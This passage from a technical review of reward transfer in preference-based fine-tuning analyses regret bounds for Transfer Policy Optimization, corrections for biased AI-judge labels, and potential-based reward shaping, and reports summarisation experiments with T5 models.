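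- **telling the sources apart:** the smaller of e^(2R) · √((1 − α)Wt) and the sum of e^(4R)/Δ_w over all imperfect sources

The first term is the usual regret of the online learner, which runs for only αt rounds.

The second term depends on whether the best source or the self-transfer policy currently has the better guarantee. The best source's gap stays at D, while the self-transfer policy's guarantee, ι, improves as data accumulates. Cov is the coverage coefficient of the mixture of all policies used so far, and √C/α is a fallback if that mixture covers the optimal policy poorly.

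The third term is the regret from not knowing which source is best. TPO chooses source w only when w's optimistic estimate is at least as high as every other source's. The true gap of w can therefore exceed min(D, ι) by no more than its bonus, which shrinks like 1/√N_w. Adding up these bonuses when W sources share the rounds gives the square root. The alternative form comes from counting uses. Ruling out source w takes about e^(4R)/Δ_w² uses, and each adds Δ_w to the regret, so the total is about e^(4R)/Δ_w.

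A very bad source therefore adds little regret. Without the exponential factor, a source with a gap of 0.5 takes about 4 uses to rule out, for a total loss of 2 reward points. A source with a gap of 0.05 takes about 400 uses, for a total loss of 20. If one source is exactly right, D is zero and the regret from transfer rounds eventually stops growing.

### Early gains from sources, later gains from self-transfer

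Huang and colleagues simplify the bound by dropping R and its exponentials and treating two stages separately. While t is below W²/D², the regret from transfer rounds is at most of order √(Wt) + Dt, which they round up to W√t. This bound doesn't include the class complexity C, so the gain over ordinary online learning comes from the sources.

Once t exceeds W²/D², the regret from telling the sources apart is at most about W/D, which is less than √t. The fixed gap D is then the larger problem, because relying on even the best source would add D to the regret in every round. Self-transfer avoids this steady growth, and when Cov is close to 1, the transfer regret grows like √t, again with no dependence on C. A good source still helps indirectly, because low regret early on means the accumulated data covers the optimal policy sooner.

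With four sources and a smallest gap of 0.05, the boundary lies at 4²/0.05² = 6,400 comparisons. This number only illustrates how the boundary scales. Restoring just the factor e^(4R), with R = 1, would move it to about 350,000. TPO chooses self-transfer whenever the lower bound for that policy is higher than the sources' estimates, so it has no fixed switching time and may alternate between self-transfer and the sources for a while.

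This example illustrates the scaling with arithmetic that is original to this report and sets every constant to 1. It uses four sources, each with a gap of 0.05, and a class complexity of 100. The last column assumes that the data already covers the optimal policy perfectly, which is the best case for self-transfer. Both columns with sources omit the contribution of the online rounds.

| Comparisons | Online learning alone | Sources without self-transfer | Sources with self-transfer |
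|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 769 | 277 | 94 | 91 |
| 6,400 | 800 | 400 | 220 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 5,080 | 692 |

With 769 comparisons, the sources cut the bound by two-thirds, and self-transfer makes almost no difference. With 100,000 comparisons, relying on the sources alone would give a worse bound than using no sources.

### Conditions that favour transfer

The example depends on having one good source. If the smallest gap were 0.5 instead of 0.05, using the sources could add as much as half a reward point to the regret in each round, and TPO would then depend on its own data from very early on.

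The number of sources, W, also matters. The regret from telling them apart grows like √(Wt), and the regret of online learning grows like √(Ct), so the sources clearly improve the bound only if W is well below C, which Huang and colleagues expect to be the usual case. For XPO, however, C is at most e^(R/β). It is the smallest number c for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/c of the probability that any candidate policy gives it, and the reference policy meets this condition with c = e^(R/β).

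With R = 1 and β = 0.5, C is therefore at most 7.4. Replacing C with W = 4 improves a square-root bound by a factor of 1.4 at best, and eight sources would make it worse. With β = 0.1, C can be as high as 22,000, and four sources could improve the bound by a factor of 74. In theory, transfer helps most when regularisation is weak, because the class of plausible policies is then much larger than the set of sources. Even then, going from 4 sources to 16 doubles the term in the bound for telling them apart, which is worthwhile only if one of the added sources is much better than the original four.

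A small budget also favours transfer, because online learning has had little time to improve, the self-transfer policy has little data, and a source's fixed gap has added up over only a few rounds. But a budget can be too small to identify the best of several sources, so a team with a few hundred labels may do better to drop the doubtful ones in advance.

### The cost of bad sources, and the choice of α

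If every source is bad, TPO wastes some rounds before detecting this. A larger and more lasting problem is that the transfer rounds may have filled the dataset with responses that provide little information about the optimal policy, and only a share α of the data comes from the online learner.

The fallback √C/α covers this case. An offline method can do about as well as the average of the online learner's policies, because those policies' responses always make up a share α of the data. The regret bound can be up to 1/α times as large as in ordinary online learning, or up to 5 times as large when α = 0.2.

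This somewhat overstates the loss, because the proof's last simplification replaces roughly √(C/α) + 1/α with √C/α. For C = 100 and α = 0.2, the earlier expression gives 27 instead of 50, against 10 for online learning alone. If the gap shrinks like 1/√t, making up the remaining factor of 2.7 takes more than seven times as many comparisons. These are worst-case bounds, and the learner would usually learn something from a mediocre source's data.

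A larger α gives more protection against bad sources but leaves fewer rounds to benefit from good ones. Huang and colleagues advise a *larger* α for a team with strong reasons to believe that one source is close to the true reward, but this appears to be a mistake. In their algorithm, α is the share of ordinary online learning, so raising it reduces the use of the trusted source. The regret bound also favors a smaller α for such a team, since the online term grows like √α while a good source keeps the transfer terms small. Their next suggestion, to let α decay to zero late in training, is consistent with the definition of α, because self-transfer should have taken over by then.

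The main result, Corollary 4.4, sets α to e^(−R/β). This makes αC at most 1, so C also disappears from the regret of the online rounds. The total regret is then of order W√T in the early stage and √T once T is large enough. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, α is 0.135, which seems sensible, but lowering β to 0.1 allows only one online round in 22,000. A team with a few thousand labels would then do no online learning and would have no fallback if its sources were bad.

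The same corollary applies when there are no sources. TPO then mixes online learning with self-transfer, and its regret is of order √T, an improvement on the √(CT) of earlier methods.

### Logarithmic regret without a source

Other work has since weakened that last claim. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference as TPO, proved that regret can grow like log T without any source. Its algorithm fits a reward model in each round, adds a bonus where the model is uncertain, and samples from the optimal policy for the reward plus the bonus.

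The improvement comes from how reward errors affect the value gap. Earlier analyses bounded the gap by the size of the reward error, which falls like 1/√t, so the sum over T rounds is of order √T. Under the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues bound the gap by the squared error divided by β. Squared errors fall like 1/t, so their sum grows only like log T.

In an example with two responses, the true rewards are 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.5. If the learner overrates the better response by 0.2, the resulting policy has a value gap of 0.0034. If it overrates it by 0.1, the gap is 0.00095. Halving the error divides the gap by 3.6 because the policy is near the maximum of a smooth objective, where small errors reduce its value very little.

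The full bound is of order (1/β) · d · log(N_R T/δ), where N_R is the number of reward functions under consideration and d is their *eluder dimension*. This dimension measures how often the learner can encounter a response on which two reward functions disagree even though they nearly agree on all the earlier data. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, d is roughly the number of features, but for a large neural network it could be enormous.

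Zhao and colleagues prove this for a learner that observes noisy rewards directly. They say the result extends readily to comparisons but don't prove it. Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for Bradley-Terry comparisons between the learner's policy and the reference policy, as in TPO. Their learner samples greedily, with no exploration bonus. Their proof instead uses the ratio limit to replace other policies with the reference policy, which introduces a factor of e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1.

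| Learner | Feedback | Main factors in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Comparisons | √(CT) |
| TPO, early stage | Comparisons | W√T |
| TPO, eventually | Comparisons | √T |
| Zhao and colleagues | Noisy rewards | (1/β) · d · log T |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | e^(1/β) · d · log T |

In small simulations with six possible responses and linear rewards, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling and learners with a bonus had very similar regret curves, though greedy sampling did slightly worse as the rounds accumulated. They set β to 1, which makes e^(1/β) only about 2.7, so the simulations don't cover the setting where the greedy guarantee is much weaker.

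Wu and colleagues have an offline result that bears even more directly on self-transfer. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed for a value gap of ε is at most about

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N_R/δ)/ε

This bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, and halving the target gap only doubles the number of comparisons, whereas under the self-transfer guarantee it quadruples the number. The factor before the logarithm rises from about 1,800 at β = 0.5 to about 80 billion at β = 0.1. Self-transfer is therefore one of several ways to avoid a dependence on class complexity, and its rate is no longer the best available. The guarantees for all of these approaches get worse in some way when regularisation is weak.

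### What remains of TPO's advantage

For any fixed class of reward functions, a logarithmic bound eventually falls below a square-root bound, but how long this takes depends on the class. With β = 0.5 and constants set to 1, (1/β) · d · log T falls below √T after about 46,000 comparisons if the reward has d = 10 features, and after about 1.8 billion if it has 1,000.

For short runs, the logarithmic bounds may offer no assurance. With 1,000 features, the same formula exceeds one reward point per comparison until T is about 20,000, so it is uninformative for a team with 769 or even 6,400 comparisons. TPO's early bound instead depends on the number of sources and the quality of the best one. Neither of the later papers considers sources, so their results do not affect this part of TPO's advantage. They mainly affect the claim that self-transfer improves on standard online learning over long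 runs.

The two lines of work could probably be combined. TPO accepts any online learner whose regret grows no faster than √(Ct), and a logarithmic learner for comparisons meets that condition. Under the present analysis, the transfer rounds would still have a √t regret bound, because the bound for the self-transfer policy shrinks only as 1/√t. If a sharper offline result improved that rate to 1/t, total regret might become logarithmic and the sources would still help early on. None of the three papers proves such a result.

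Even the early advantage comes from comparing upper bounds. Proving that a source saves labels would also require showing that every learner without a source needs more of them. Kim and colleagues cite worst-case results that partly show this, but only for a reference policy that almost never generates the best response. If the reference policy generates good responses fairly often, the theory doesn't rule out that a well-designed learner would do equally well without a source.

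## Theory: what happens when the borrowed reward supplies labels or part of the objective

In Transfer Policy Optimization, people label every comparison, so a bad source wastes rounds without changing the training target. But if the source supplies the labels, or the team adds the source's score to the reward, the learner fits the source's errors along with people's preferences.

### Several imperfect labellers and no trusted one

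Shi and colleagues study a learner that gets all its labels from M imperfect sources, which may be reward models, AI judges or unrepresentative annotators. In each of K rounds, the current policy writes one response, the reference policy writes another, and every source labels the pair. An ideal judge, whose preferences define success, would pick the first response with probability p*, while source m picks it with probability p_m. A budget ω limits each source's total deviation over the run:

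Σ |p_m − p*| ≤ ω, summed over the K rounds

The deviations can follow any pattern within the budget. They may be small and constant, or large for one kind of response and zero elsewhere.

Regret here means lost win rate against the reference policy, according to the ideal judge. Each round adds the best policy's win rate minus the current policy's. There is no KL penalty.

Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order at most √(K/M) + ω. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. The √(K/M) term comes from random noise, which the learner reduces by averaging M labels for the same pair. Averaging does not reduce the ω term, because all the sources may err in the same direction.

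The two bounds match only in K, M and ω. If the reward is linear in d features, both parts of the upper bound are d times larger, so d = 20 and ω = 500 give a bound of 10,000, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds. These results also assume that the learner knows how its actions change the situation, which is true for plain text generation because each token is added to the text so far. For an agent in an unfamiliar environment, the bound has another term of order √K, which extra labellers don't reduce.

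The proof that ω is unavoidable uses a case with two possible responses. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference response 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Every source labels by flipping a fair coin, so it is off by at most five percentage points per round and stays within a budget of 500 over 10,000 rounds. However many such sources there are, their labels contain no information about which response is better, so on average the learner chooses wrongly half the time and loses 250 wins.

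### Why simple pooling does worse

Shi and colleagues show that an optimistic learner can have regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K, if it takes the obvious approach of pooling all the labels, fitting one model to them and treating any error as random noise. Their proof translates the problem into a linear bandit with corrupted rewards and takes the ω√K regret from earlier work on such bandits.

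The factor of √K comes from unfamiliar responses. When the learner has little data on some kind of summary, a few biased labels can change its estimate a lot. In a linear model, bias shifts any response's estimated reward by at most ω times the learner's uncertainty about that response. The sum of those uncertainties over K rounds grows like √K.

The remedy is to weight each comparison by 1/√max(U, 1), where U measures how much the reward models that still fit the data differ on this pair, relative to how much they differ on earlier pairs. A familiar pair has U below 1 and gets full weight, a pair with U = 4 gets half weight, and a pair with U = 25 gets a fifth. This caps how far any one label can move the estimate, and a larger assumed budget means a tighter cap. The combined effect of the bias is then no larger than that of ordinary noise. However, the learner takes longer to learn about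 unfamiliar responses, which adds regret of order ω. The weights limit the damage from labels that the learner cannot yet check against others, but they don't identify which labels are wrong.

### Where bias overtakes noise

Bias overtakes noise when ω reaches √(K/M). With K = 10,000 and M = 4, this threshold is a budget of 50, which averages to a deviation of half a percentage point per comparison. The table sets all constants and d to 1.

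| Average deviation | ω | Weighted learner, √(K/M) + ω | Simple pooling, min(ω√K, K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 points | 500 | 550 | 10,000 |

With a steady bias of five points, going from 4 sources to 100 lowers the weighted learner's bound only from 550 to 510. A longer run doesn't help, because a constant bias makes ω grow in proportion to K. Bias outweighs noise once the average deviation exceeds 1/√(KM). This threshold is higher for shorter runs, and is about two points with M = 3 sources and K = 769 comparisons.

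A bias of five points is small for a borrowed scorer. In the earlier example of mixed labels, people picked summary A 80 per cent of the time and the scorer picked it 30 per cent, a deviation of 50 points.

Not every deviation does harm. If people prefer A 80 per cent of the time and the scorer labels A the winner 70 per cent of the time, ω grows by 0.1 per round, but A is still the better choice, so a learner judged only on winning comparisons loses nothing. Under the KL penalty, the size of the preference also matters. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces A 94 per cent of the time, while a policy trained on the scorer's labels produces it 84 per cent of the time and has a value gap of 0.03.

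The larger practical problem is that the algorithm needs an upper limit on ω to set its weights, and nobody knows ω. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M), which preserves the good rate as long as ω is no larger. If ω exceeds the limit, the guarantee may fail altogether. Comparing the sources gives only partial information about ω. If two sources differ by ten points on a pair, at least one is off by five or more, but four sources that all overrate long summaries will agree and look reliable.

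### What a trusted human sample adds

The learner in this model never observes human choices known to be right, and adding them changes the problem. In the coin-flip example, no number of coin flips would reveal that one of the responses has a five-point advantage over the reference response. But 400 human comparisons between the two would estimate the win rate with a standard error of 2.5 points, which would put that advantage two standard errors from zero.

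A trusted sample also makes the cheap labels usable, because the team can measure their bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of summaries and picks the longer one 70 per cent of the time. People then label a random 500 of those pairs. They pick the longer summary in 58 per cent of the 500, while the judge picks it in 71 per cent. The judge's bias is therefore about 13 points, and the corrected estimate is that people would pick the longer summary in 57 per cent of all 10,000 pairs.

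*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies this idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss on AI labels − loss on human labels)

where the difference in brackets uses only the pairs that people also labelled. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use the same correction for models that generate images. They prove that the corrected loss equals the human loss on average, however bad the AI labels are.

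They also rewrite the correction as a change to the labels, which makes it easier to see why it can be noisy. With 10,000 pairs and 500 human labels, each disagreement counts 20 times. If the person picked the first response (a label of 1) and the AI judge picked the second (a label of 0), training uses a label of 20. In the opposite case, it uses −19. These extreme values cancel the bias on average but make the result noisy when disagreements are frequent.

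A simple calculation shows how much the AI labels can save. It assumes that the preference rate being estimated is near one half, AI labels are unlimited, and the judge errs equally often in both directions. The middle column shows the results with the correction applied in full. The last column shows them with the AI labels scaled down by the constant that minimizes noise.

| Disagreement between AI and human labels | 500 human labels are worth, full correction | 500 human labels are worth, best scaling |
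|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2,500 | 2,632 |
| 10 per cent | 1,250 | 1,389 |
| 22 per cent | 568 | 728 |
| 38 per cent | 329 | 531 |

Above 25 per cent disagreement, the full correction is worse than discarding the AI labels. At 10 per cent disagreement, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 2.5 in this example. The theorem in *A Statistical Framework* suggests a tenfold reduction, because the error from the human sample in its bound shrinks like √(ν/n) instead of √(1/n), where ν is the disagreement rate and n the number of human labels. The difference comes from constants that the bound leaves out.

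### Tests of the correction

The main experiments in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* flip 40 per cent of the human labels in each dataset at random to imitate an AI judge, then restore the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. On summarisation, a small Qwen model trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO beat reference summaries 65.0 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The corrected loss raised this to 78.8 per cent, close to the 80.4 per cent from training on true labels alone.

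Random flips are relatively easy to handle because they weaken every preference without reversing any. A harder test used a small language model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of people, and the two agreed on 62 per cent of dialogue pairs. The win rate rose from 72.3 per cent with the mixture to 79.1 per cent with the correction, compared with 83.7 per cent for training on the larger model's labels alone. The larger model also judged the results, so this test provides little evidence of how human readers would judge them.

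None of these comparisons includes a model trained only on the trusted fifth of the data. By the calculation above, labels with 38 or 40 per cent disagreement should add very little to a trusted sample, so the improvement may come mostly from preventing the bad labels from overriding the good ones. The online version of the method gives results consistent with this. On summarisation, correction raised the win rate from 66.2 to 71.7 per cent, and giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it further to 77.6 per cent. This was still well below the 85.3 per cent achieved with trusted labels throughout.

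The correction also depends on where the human labels come from. If the borrowed scorer was trained on the same labels, it will agree with them unusually often, and its bias will look smaller than it is. Pham and colleagues therefore require the AI labeller's training data to be independent of the data used for the correction.

In online training the policy keeps changing, so a bias measured on earlier summaries may not apply to current ones. The online method in *A Statistical Framework* therefore reweights each human-labelled pair. The weight depends on how likely the current policy is to write one response and the reference policy the other, compared with how likely the policy that produced the pair was to write both. If the reference policy wrote both, the weight is the ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's for one response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1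 and the weights are not capped, this ratio can reach 7.4 with β = 0.5 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. Collecting fresh human labels in every round avoids such weights but costs more.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that choosing informative pairs can cause the same problem. For example, a judge may overrate long summaries and underrate plain ones. These errors may cancel in a random sample, but not when the learner asks mostly about long summaries.

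Their method models the judge's log-odds as the human reward difference plus a bias term, and fits both at once. It then chooses pairs that help distinguish reward from bias. If the longer summary is also the better one in every pair, no number of judge labels can separate a preference for quality from a preference for length, so pairs with a short, good summary and a long, poor one are more informative.

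Du and colleagues tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They used 17 AI judges and between 32 and 512 new human labels, and measured the value gap against a reward model fitted to separate human data. Their selection rule reduced the gap by 29 per cent compared with a rule that ignores the bias term, but accuracy at predicting people's choices was 58.3 per cent, compared with 58.2 for random selection. The method also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and AI judges, which are not counted among the new labels. In simulations with few such comparisons, the rule that ignores the bias term did better.

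Correcting a judge for a suspected bias without checking human preferences can make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from a judge's verdicts on a dataset where the reference ranking favoured detailed answers. The judge then recovered 52 per cent of the top two answers, down from 58 per cent. A judge's preference for length is an error only to the extent that people don't share it, and measuring that requires human comparisons.

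### Adding the source's score to the reward

If the policy maximises r_human + λ · r_source with a fixed λ, it converges to the optimum for r* + λ · r_source instead of r*, even with unlimited human labels.

In the earlier three-response example, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 0.5, the effect is as follows.

| Term added to the true reward | Probability of the best response | Value gap |
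|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0 |
| 0.5 × reversed source | 0.506 | 0.034 |
| 1 × reversed source | 0.333 | 0.154 |
| 2 × reversed source | 0.090 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 × good source | 0.734 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 × the true reward itself | 0.786 | 0.020 |

With λ = 1, the reversed source exactly cancels the human signal, and the policy returns to the reference policy. With λ = 2, the policy is the one the reversed source would produce alone.

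Even a perfect source does some harm when its reward is added to the objective. Adding half of the true reward to itself has the same effect as cutting β from 0.5 to 0.33, so the policy moves further from the reference policy than it should. A weighted average, (1 − w) · r_human + w · r_source, avoids this error because a perfect source then leaves the target unchanged.

An average can be worthwhile while human data is scarce. Take two summaries that people like about equally. After n human comparisons, the squared error in their estimated reward difference is about 4/n. Suppose the source's error on this difference is 0.4, or 0.16 when squared. The weight on the source that minimises the expected squared error is

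w = 25/(n + 25)

and the remaining error is 4/(n + 25). The source is thus worth 25 human comparisons of this pair, whether the team has 25 others or 2,500. The right weight falls from 0.5 at 25 comparisons to 0.01 at 2,500. A team that kept it at 0.5 would get no more accuracy from 2,500 comparisons than from 99 used alone.

A team can get the same benefit without setting a schedule by training the reward model to learn only the difference between human preferences and the source. The total reward is r_source + g, and the team fits g to human comparisons with a mild penalty on its size. With no data, g is zero and the total reward equals r_source, but given plenty of data, g corrects the source's errors as long as the network can represent them.

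### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to add a reward without changing the optimal policy. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, an arbitrary extra reward can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form is always safe. It assigns a potential Φ to every state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

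whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. A robot looking for an exit could use closeness to the exit as the potential. It then gets a small reward for each step in the right direction and loses the same amount for each step back, so walking in circles earns nothing.

For a summary written token by token, the state is the text so far, and the borrowed scorer could supply the potential. With γ = 1, the shaping terms over the whole summary add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the final potential must be zero in tasks of finite length. If the potential goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.7 as the summary improves, the scorer adds 0.3 and then 0.4, and the last step subtracts 0.7. A team that omits this subtraction adds the source's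 full score to the reward and loses the guarantee.

After the last step, only −Φ(prompt) remains, which is the same for every response. In single-turn RLHF, where theory treats the whole response as one action, an added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it has the same value for every response that the reference policy can write. Such a term contains no information about which response is better, so the guarantee excludes the information that makes a borrowed reward useful.

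The same limit applies to any learned shaping term that scores complete responses, such as the one *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines with a base reward model. Unless the term gives every response to a given prompt the same score, the 1999 result doesn't guarantee that the target stays the same.

Shaping can still help within a response, because intermediate rewards make it easier for the optimiser to identify which tokens helped. That might save computation, but it doesn't replace human judgements. Shaping can also fail, because leaving the optimum unchanged doesn't guarantee that training reaches it quickly. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) cites a finding that shaping with another policy's value function was harmful. Bonuses that aren't potential-based are riskier. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated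 bonuses for each step can favour longer runs, and a bonus for every sentence the scorer rates highly would similarly encourage long summaries.

The theory extends to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, but the learner then has to undo the added term when it acts. In the three-response example, it divides each response's probability by exp(λ · r_source/β) and rescales, which turns 0.506 back into 0.665. This recovers the right policy by removing the source's influence, so the source can help only during learning.

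### Letting the weight decay

Reducing λ over time also eventually removes the source's influence, because the optimal policy changes smoothly with the reward and the added term disappears. The shaping guarantee doesn't cover this decay. It allows the potential to change during training, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that the guarantee requires the potential-based structure and does not extend to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

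For small λ, the added term causes a value gap roughly proportional to λ². A learner that already has the true reward but keeps half of the reversed source in the objective for 10,000 rounds loses about 337 reward points in total. If λ starts at 0.5 and falls like 1/√t, where t is the round, the total loss is less than 0.3. With a slower decay, like 1/t^(1/4), the loss would grow like √T over T rounds, as fast as TPO's entire regret bound.

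A fast decay limits the damage from a bad source but gives up the help of a good one early. The best schedule depends on the source's error. In the formula w = 25/(n + 25), for example, the 25 comes from an assumed error of 0.4. If the error were 0.1, the source would be worth 400 comparisons and should keep its influence much longer. Estimating that error requires human comparisons.

Even after λ decays to zero, the source can still affect the data and the policy. Adding half of a source to the reward widens the reward's range from 1 to 1.5. At β = 0.5, the policy may then make a response up to 20 times rarer than under the reference policy, compared with the earlier limit of 7.4. Annotators therefore see few examples of the responses that the source underrates, and training may be slow to make those responses more common again. Once λ reaches zero, a team can retrain the final policy from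 the reference policy using only the human-fitted reward. This takes more computation but no new labels, although it cannot replace missing judgements of responses that annotators never saw.

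## Experiments with simulated annotators

Huang and colleagues tested reward transfer with a *simulated annotator*, a reward model used in place of human annotators. It can score tens of thousands of summaries cheaply, and researchers can read the true reward directly from its scores instead of inferring it from choices. The experiments use the borrowed scorers only to propose summaries, and every label comes from the simulated annotator.

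### Selecting sources by win rate

The practical version of TPO chooses sources by win rate instead of estimated value. A source's win rate is the share of prompts on which the annotator prefers its response to the current model's, and a team can estimate it by counting labels that it is buying anyway. For each new prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes each source's win rate so far and adds a bonus that shrinks with every use of that source.
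2. It compares these totals with a fixed score for the current model. A model's win rate against itself is 0.5, but Huang and colleagues raised the score to 0.55, so a source has to win by a clear margin.
3. The candidate with the highest total supplies the response, and the annotator's verdict updates its win rate.

At the end of each round, DPO or a similar method trains the current model on the collected pairs.

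This is a standard approach to the *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of dividing a limited number of attempts among options of unknown quality. The sum of the estimate and the bonus is called an *upper confidence bound*. In these experiments, the bonus is 1/√n after n uses, so a source with a true win rate of 0.45 falls below the threshold after about 100 uses, and a source at 0.50 after about 400. With four useless sources at 0.50, the algorithm would use about 1,600 prompts before dropping them all.

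If no source passes the threshold, the current model generates every response and training is ordinary online learning. The practical version has no fixed share α of online rounds and no separate self-transfer policy, because the current model fills both roles. This makes the algorithm easy to add to existing training methods, but the regret bounds for theoretical TPO don't apply to it.

### How much a win rate reveals about coverage

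Huang and colleagues justify the change with Lemma 5.1, which connects win rates to the coverage coefficient. Let w be the win rate of policy p against some comparator policy, D the comparator's value gap, and γ any positive number. Then

Cov(p) ≥ 1 / (√((γ + 2w) · log((1 + γ)/γ)) + √(D/(2β)))

Two policies that generate similar responses must win about equally often against each other. So if the annotator nearly always prefers the comparator's responses to those of policy p, the two policies' responses overlap little. If the comparator is also close to optimal, p rarely generates the responses that the optimal policy does, so p's coverage coefficient is high.

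This is a lower bound, so it can show that a source is bad but not that it is good. The bound is strongest when the comparator is optimal, which makes D zero. The second column below gives the values for the best γ in that case (original calculations).

| Win rate against the optimal policy | Minimum coverage from Lemma 5.1 | Minimum coverage from a shorter proof |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 1 | 1 |
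| 20% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 5% | 1.48 | 2.19 |
| 1% | 2.75 | 7.55 |

Coverage is never below 1, so the lemma is uninformative unless a source loses more than three-quarters of its comparisons with the optimal policy. The published proof also appears to drop a factor of two at one step. This is harmless when the comparator is optimal, because applying Jensen's inequality to the same measure of overlap, the sum of √(p · π*) over all responses, gives the square of the lemma's bound, shown in the third column.

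Even the sharper bound is not useful in the setting of the earlier examples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the worst response beats the best one 27 per cent of the time, so no source can have a win rate below 25 per cent. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the source that reverses the true order wins 37 per cent of its comparisons with the optimal policy, although its coverage coefficient is 5.17. The lemma would be useful only with a wider range of rewards or an annotator who makes fewer mistakes.

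The optimal policy is unknown in practice, so the algorithm uses the current model as the comparator, which may be far from optimal early in training. If that model's value gap is at least 2β, the second term alone makes the bound uninformative. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the reference policy has a gap of 0.39, almost twice the limit of 0.2, so the lemma would not be useful in the first round.

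The lemma also applies in the other direction. A source that wins nearly every comparison with a near-optimal policy has little overlap with that policy, so its coverage must also be poor. Such a source may win by moving far from the reference policy, which incurs a large KL penalty, and in theory the learner should discard it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix remark that their practical algorithm deliberately prioritizes it instead, because it probably covers high-reward responses and could help in practical training.

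The three-response example, again with β = 0.5, shows a mild case of this conflict. Best-of-4 sampling with a correct ranking wins 52.5 per cent of its comparisons with the optimal policy, while the source that scores the responses 0.8, 0.6 and 0 wins 48.2 per cent. Selecting by win rate therefore favours best-of-4, even though its coverage coefficient is higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.07. The case for win rates thus depends much more on experiments than on the lemma.

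### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles from XSum. Their simulated annotator was a reward model a hundred times larger, which Dong and colleagues had built from Llama 3 8B. The four sources were ROUGE, BERTScore, and the log-probabilities of T5-base (250 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million).

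Training a source policy for each scorer would have taken a lot of compute, so the experiment used best-of-32 sampling. The current model generated 36 summaries of each article, and the selected source ranked 32 of them. The annotator scored the top four from that ranking and the four unranked summaries. The summaries with the highest and lowest scores became a training pair. Training ran for three rounds of 10,000 prompts, with three random seeds.

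A source "wins" in this set-up if its four summaries include the best of the eight. A scorer that ranks at random would win 50 per cent of the time, and one that ranks exactly as the annotator does would win 32 times in 36, or 89 per cent.

Best-of-32 also limits a source to summaries that the current model already writes occasionally. If the model writes a very good summary one time in five hundred, at least one appears among eight samples for 1.6 per cent of articles, and among 36 samples for 7.0 per cent. An ideal scorer could thus show the annotator a very good summary for about four times as many articles. Huang and colleagues also tried training on summaries that T5-base and T5-large wrote themselves, but this worked less well. They suspect that T5-small was very unlikely to produce such summaries, and that this mismatch made learning harder.

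For the evaluation, each trained model summarised 10,000 test articles, and the same reward model determined which of two summaries was better. The table gives the win rates of practical TPO as percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss function.

| Training method and round | Against no transfer | Against ROUGE alone | Against T5-large alone |
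|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.1 | 49.5 ± 0.9 |
| DPO, round 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6 | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 0.4 |
| DPO, round 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| IPO, round 1 | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 50.4 ± 1.6 | 49.9 ± 0.4 |
| IPO, round 2 | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 52.3 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.3 |
| IPO, round 3 | 55.3 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.5 | 50.3 ± 0.5 |
| XPO, round 1 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 53.4 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.3 |
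| XPO, round 2 | 51.6 ± 1.3 | 54.7 ± 1.6 | 49.1 ± 1.3 |
| XPO, round 3 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 53.8 ± 2.9 | 49.2 ± 1.1 |

Transfer helped with all three training methods, but not by much. A win rate of 54 per cent means that the model trained without transfer still writes the better summary for 46 articles in a hundred. The intervals come from only three runs. If they assume a normal distribution, using the t-distribution appropriate for three runs would make them 2.2 times as wide. The gains for DPO and IPO in round 3 would still be clear, but the win rate for XPO would be 52.2 ± 3.5 per cent, which is compatible with no gain.

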